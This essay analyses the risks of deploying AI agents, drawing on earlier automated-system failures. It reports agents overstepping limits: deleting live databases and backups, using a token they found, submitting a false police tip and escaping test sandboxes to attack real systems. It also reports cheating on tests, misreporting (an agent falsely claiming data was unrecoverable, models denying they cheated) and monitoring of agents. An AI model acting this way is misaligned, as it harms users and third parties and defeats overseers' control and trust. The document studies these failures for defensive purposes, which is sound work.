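Errors also add up over the steps of a task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the agent notices and fixes nine mistakes in ten, the success rate rises to 90%. Both figures assume that errors are independent, and often they aren't. For example, an agent that opens the wrong customer's record at step 3 may carry out the remaining 97 steps perfectly, but on the wrong customer.

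The size of the damage depends largely on what the agent has access to and how long it runs before anyone looks:

worst-case loss = actions per hour × hours until someone notices × loss per action

Suppose an agent that issues 500 refunds an hour starts overpaying each one by $40. If the error starts on a Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, the company loses $1.2 million. A rule that pauses the agent after 200 refunds until a person has checked a sample would limit the loss to $8,000.

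Agents also have advantages over the earlier systems. MiDAS couldn't read the form that Nathan Gazza faxed to the Michigan agency, but a current agent could read it, compare it with his pay records and draft a letter to his employer. An agent that writes software can run tests on its own work. HMRC could test its suspensions only on real families, but a deployer can copy its systems and let an agent attempt the same jobs thousands of times without affecting anyone.

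Newer models are also much less reckless in tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of test results from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a failure rate of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. A harder test, in which testers wrote the start of the model's response, still produced destructive actions in 18–25% of cases, down from 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

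### Three deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that nobody could restore the data, which was false. Lemkin's ban on changes had existed only as an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

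That December, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, work on a tool that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the agent had deleted and rebuilt the tool's environment, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI". It said an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the permissions, but both accounts can be true. The agent chose a drastic fix, and the access settings allowed it. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems.

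In the third case, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported in April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent ran into a login problem while working on a test system, and it used an access token, which works like a password, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete storage. The backups were deleted because they were on the same storage as the database, but the hosting company later recovered the data.

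Lemkin relied on an instruction, Amazon on incorrect access settings, and Crane on a token that could do more than its owner realized. In all three cases, a list of what the agent could actually change would have revealed the danger before the agent acted.

### A false tip about a murder

Agents can also harm people who have no connection with the deployer. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one test, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form.

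Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The safeguard that worked was the police's spam filter, which kept the tip from reaching investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic notified them in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Press accounts put it at two months, but by these dates it was nearly 12 weeks.

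Anthropic had instructed the model not to buy anything, log in, open accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because any action the writer didn't think of is forbidden by default.

In other incidents that Anthropic described, Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. It says the effects were minimal, and it has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behavior. Anthropic found and published these cases itself. A deployer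 that never searched its logs would look more careful because it would have no cases to report.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than what happened in its cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that one model uploaded a malicious package to a public code library and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

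The cause arose between two organizations, as it did in HMRC's accidental five-year search of travel records. Barkett and colleagues note that OpenAI also had an incident in July 2026, when agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another company's live systems.

The Next Web's title gives the number of records Anthropic had to search to find four incidents. At one minute per record, a person would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to read them. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, so the monitor is a flagging system, and the base rate of incidents is far lower than in any of the earlier cases.

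Suppose a monitor catches all four incidents and wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 100,000. It would produce about 4,800 false flags, so its precision would be below 0.1%. It could still be worth using, because one person spending 10 minutes on each flag could check them all in about 20 weeks, and a false flag wastes only the reviewer's time.

Searching old logs finds harm only after it has happened. Anthropic now also runs a classifier during its tests that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This restores a pause between the error and its effect, at least for the kinds of action the classifier recognizes.

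### The choice of model

Most deployers buy the model that runs their agent, and models vary greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of its safety tests. One test ran 20 models through 25 scenarios to measure reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies whoever scores the task without doing it properly. The first four figures below come from the tracker, and the last from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

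| Model | Vendor | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A vendor's name is therefore a poor substitute for testing each model. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a deployer that tests one and later switches to another to save money may end up with an agent that behaves very differently.

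Some of the cheating would do damage outside a test. In one run Faisal describes, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

These rates don't carry over directly to ordinary work, because the scenarios give the agent an opportunity to cheat, and many real tasks don't. Suppose a company gives its agent 5,000 tasks a month, and 2% of them contain an obstacle like those in the test. It should expect about 63 incidents of cheating a month with the worst model and about one with the best. Chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but it may explain the gap between 0.8% and 1.1%, because Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, which could mean as few as 125 runs per model.

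A deployer that measures only finished tasks would miss cheating by its agents. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and audited 1,518 runs. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching the internet for published solutions and reading the answer from the test's own files. A manager who looked only at the pass rate would have overestimated the agents' ability by more than half.

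Telling the models not to cheat helped, but not enough. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more with an instruction against cheating than without one. Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is even less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. An agent can usefully check its own work for honest mistakes, but someone else has to check for cheating.

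### When the organization pushes the agent

Deadlines and pressure from managers contributed to several of the earlier failures. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Workerville*, tested whether similar pressures change the conduct of agents. They wrote 210 workplace tasks, each with an opportunity to do something unsafe, and ran each task under 16 sets of organizational conditions with six leading models. The tasks stayed the same, while the researchers changed three things around the agent:

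- the supervisor, a simulated user who either backed safe procedure or pushed for immediate progress
- the other agents on the team, who either warned against shortcuts or treated them as normal
- the agent's long-term memory, which held records that encouraged either caution or resentment and acting first.

AI judges, whose verdicts people had validated, decided whether the agent had disclosed restricted information, done something destructive or delivered substandard work. Negative conditions raised the rates of these three kinds of misconduct by between 21 and 48 percentage points, and the rates rose in all six models. Agents disclosed restricted information in 16.5% of cases when none of the three conditions was negative, 60.1% when two were, and 50.3% when all three were. The rate may have been lower with three than with two because hostile messages from every side made the situation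 look more like an attack, but that is a guess.

The experiment is well controlled, but it partly measured obedience. Besides creating a tense atmosphere, the negative supervisor asked the agent to act before approval, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations. An agent that complied was following bad orders, which is a different problem from becoming careless under stress. Every task also contained a trap, so the 16.5% figure doesn't estimate how often agents leak information at work.

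The evidence that agents influence one another is stronger. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which shared a record of their teammates' work. The agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of those that had seen an accepted cheat from a teammate.

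A teammate's cheat still influenced agents after an AI reviewer had rejected it, and 34% of those who saw it cheated. The habit also carried over to a different problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

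This looks like a fast version of the normalization of deviance, though the agents were copying an example they could see, whereas NASA was reassured by years of uneventful flights. A deployer that runs many agents on a shared record should delete rejected cheats from it, not just mark them. Pressure on agents is also easier to audit than pressure in a human workplace, because it is written in the prompts, where an auditor can look for instructions such as "don't wait for approval".

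### What is known about deployers?

There is little good evidence on how ordinary organizations govern AI agents, although experiments show what agents do under given conditions. Salahuddin and colleagues identify ten causes of failure in how public bodies govern AI, and several fit agents well. One is speed asymmetry, which means that an employee can adopt a new tool in minutes while a rule about it takes months or years. Another is what they call a governance vacuum, in which the IT, security, legal and purchasing departments have defined jobs but none is responsible for what front-line staff do with AI, so nobody is accountable when something goes wrong.

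The paper is conceptual. Its list hasn't yet been tested with interviews or case studies, and its subject is cybersecurity, not agents in particular. It cites a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard, in which more than 80% of workers used AI tools their employer hadn't approved and 52% had received no AI safety training. Many of these tools were probably chatbots. A chatbot can leak what an employee types into it, but an agent running on the employee's account can also change or delete whatever the employee can. The paper also compares five widely used governance frameworks with its list and finds that none deals with unapproved AI use in enough practical detail for a public body.

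*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. It classifies 622 of them as destructive actions and rates 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Software assigned these labels, and nobody has verified the reports. People also rarely post about an agent that did its job, so these figures can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They are better evidence that destructive actions happen outside laboratories and that most reported incidents do little damage, since about 79% caused no real harm or a loss the user could recover.

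### The signs, restated

The table takes the nine warning signs from the earlier failures, plus the tenth suggested by HMRC's case (a major change after the pilot), and adapts them to AI agents. Nobody has validated the original signs or the adapted ones.

| Original sign | Version for an agent |
|---|---|
| No accuracy test on the deployer's own population | No trial on the deployer's own tasks, in a copy of its systems |
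| No estimate of precision | No estimate of harmful actions per task |
| A pilot that counts successes but not false positives | A pilot that counts finished tasks without checking how the agent finished them |
| A risk list that names only publicity | Unchanged |
| Savings booked in advance | Unchanged |
| Staff cut or replaced as the system arrives | Loss of the people who could do the work by hand or spot a bad result |
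| No named owner | Unchanged for the project as a whole |
| Penalty before contact | Irreversible action before approval |
| No record of outcomes | Logs that nobody samples |
| Major change between pilot and rollout | New model, tool or permission without a new test |

The accuracy test needs the most thought. Deployers have to test the agent on their own tasks. These should include tasks with a problem, such as an expired password or a missing file, because several of the documented incidents began when an agent ran into an obstacle. As with false alerts, 3,000 independent trials without a harmful action would put the rate of harmful actions below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, provided the real tasks resemble those tested.

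An agent that edits files or makes payments produces no flags, so precision has no direct meaning for it. The nearest equivalent is the number of harmful actions divided by the number of tasks. Severity matters more than it did with flags. At 5,000 tasks a month, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means five harmful actions a month, which is tolerable if they are misnamed files but disastrous if they are deleted databases. The deployer therefore needs a separate rate and limit for each kind of harm. The base rate still matters, because an agent that takes harmful actions only when it meets an obstacle will do more harm where obstacles are common.

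The warning sign about pilots applies to agents almost unchanged, as the gap between 41.5% and 26.1% in the hacking exercises illustrates. So do the signs about publicity and savings, although early savings are probably as common among successful agent projects as among failed ones. The loss of staff may matter more than with earlier systems, because somebody has to do a faulty agent's work while it is stopped.

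Keeping records is easier with agents because the software can log every action. Rite Aid's staff had to enter by hand whether an alert was correct, and mostly didn't. With agents, the equivalent failure is keeping a complete log that nobody reads. A deployer could check 100 randomly chosen tasks a month from beginning to end, in addition to whatever its monitoring software flags.

The tenth sign is less useful for AI agents, because nearly every agent project will go through a major change after its pilot. Vendors release new versions of their models every few months. It is more useful to check whether the deployer repeated its test after the change.

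Three more signs have no close counterpart among the original nine:

- The agent can change or delete live data, and nobody has tested how to restore it. Crane's backups existed but were on the storage that the agent deleted.
- Nothing limits how much the agent can spend or how many actions it can take before a person looks. HMRC's cap of 50 new enquiries a week did this job in its second rollout.
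- No particular person is responsible for each agent. A project can have a senior owner while employees create dozens of agents that the owner has never heard of.

Problems with an agent's permissions or with backups may turn out to be the most useful warning signs on the list because they are easy to check. An auditor can read the permissions and try to restore a backup in an afternoon, but has to rely on judgment to decide whether a company has a healthy attitude to risk.

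### Where the comparison breaks down

The strongest reason to doubt the analogy is that the mistakes harm different people. In the shop and benefit cases, the people wrongly flagged suffered most of the harm. When an agent deletes a company's database, the company suffers first and notices quickly. Replit and Amazon both announced new safeguards after their incidents. Failures of this kind have more in common with ordinary computer outages, which engineers have long handled with backups, narrow permissions and gradual releases. Someone who wants to predict them might learn more from the history of outages than from Robodebt.

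Agents are also improving faster than the organizations around them, so a bad result for one model may be out of date by the time a regulator reads it. Better models could make some of the signs irrelevant, just as Roseville's camera angles wouldn't matter if plates were never misread. But an agent that rarely fails may get wider permissions and less attention, so a lower error rate doesn't guarantee less damage. If an agent takes a tenth as many harmful actions per task but gets 20 times as many tasks, the total number of harmful actions doubles.

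The list also omits indirect prompt injection, a danger that the older systems hardly faced. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads the text may follow them. Gray Swan tests for it separately. A deployer could have none of the original nine signs and still be vulnerable, since those signs all concern the deployer's own carelessness. Narrow permissions and spending limits would reduce the damage, but a trial without such attacks would not reveal the weakness.

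The analogy holds best for agents whose actions affect people outside the organization. If a benefits agency let an agent read claims, write to claimants and stop payments, mistakes would again harm people with little power to object, and the agency would again record those mistakes as savings. The false tip in Philadelphia also fits. It did Anthropic no harm when it happened, and nobody at the company told the police about it for nearly 12 weeks.
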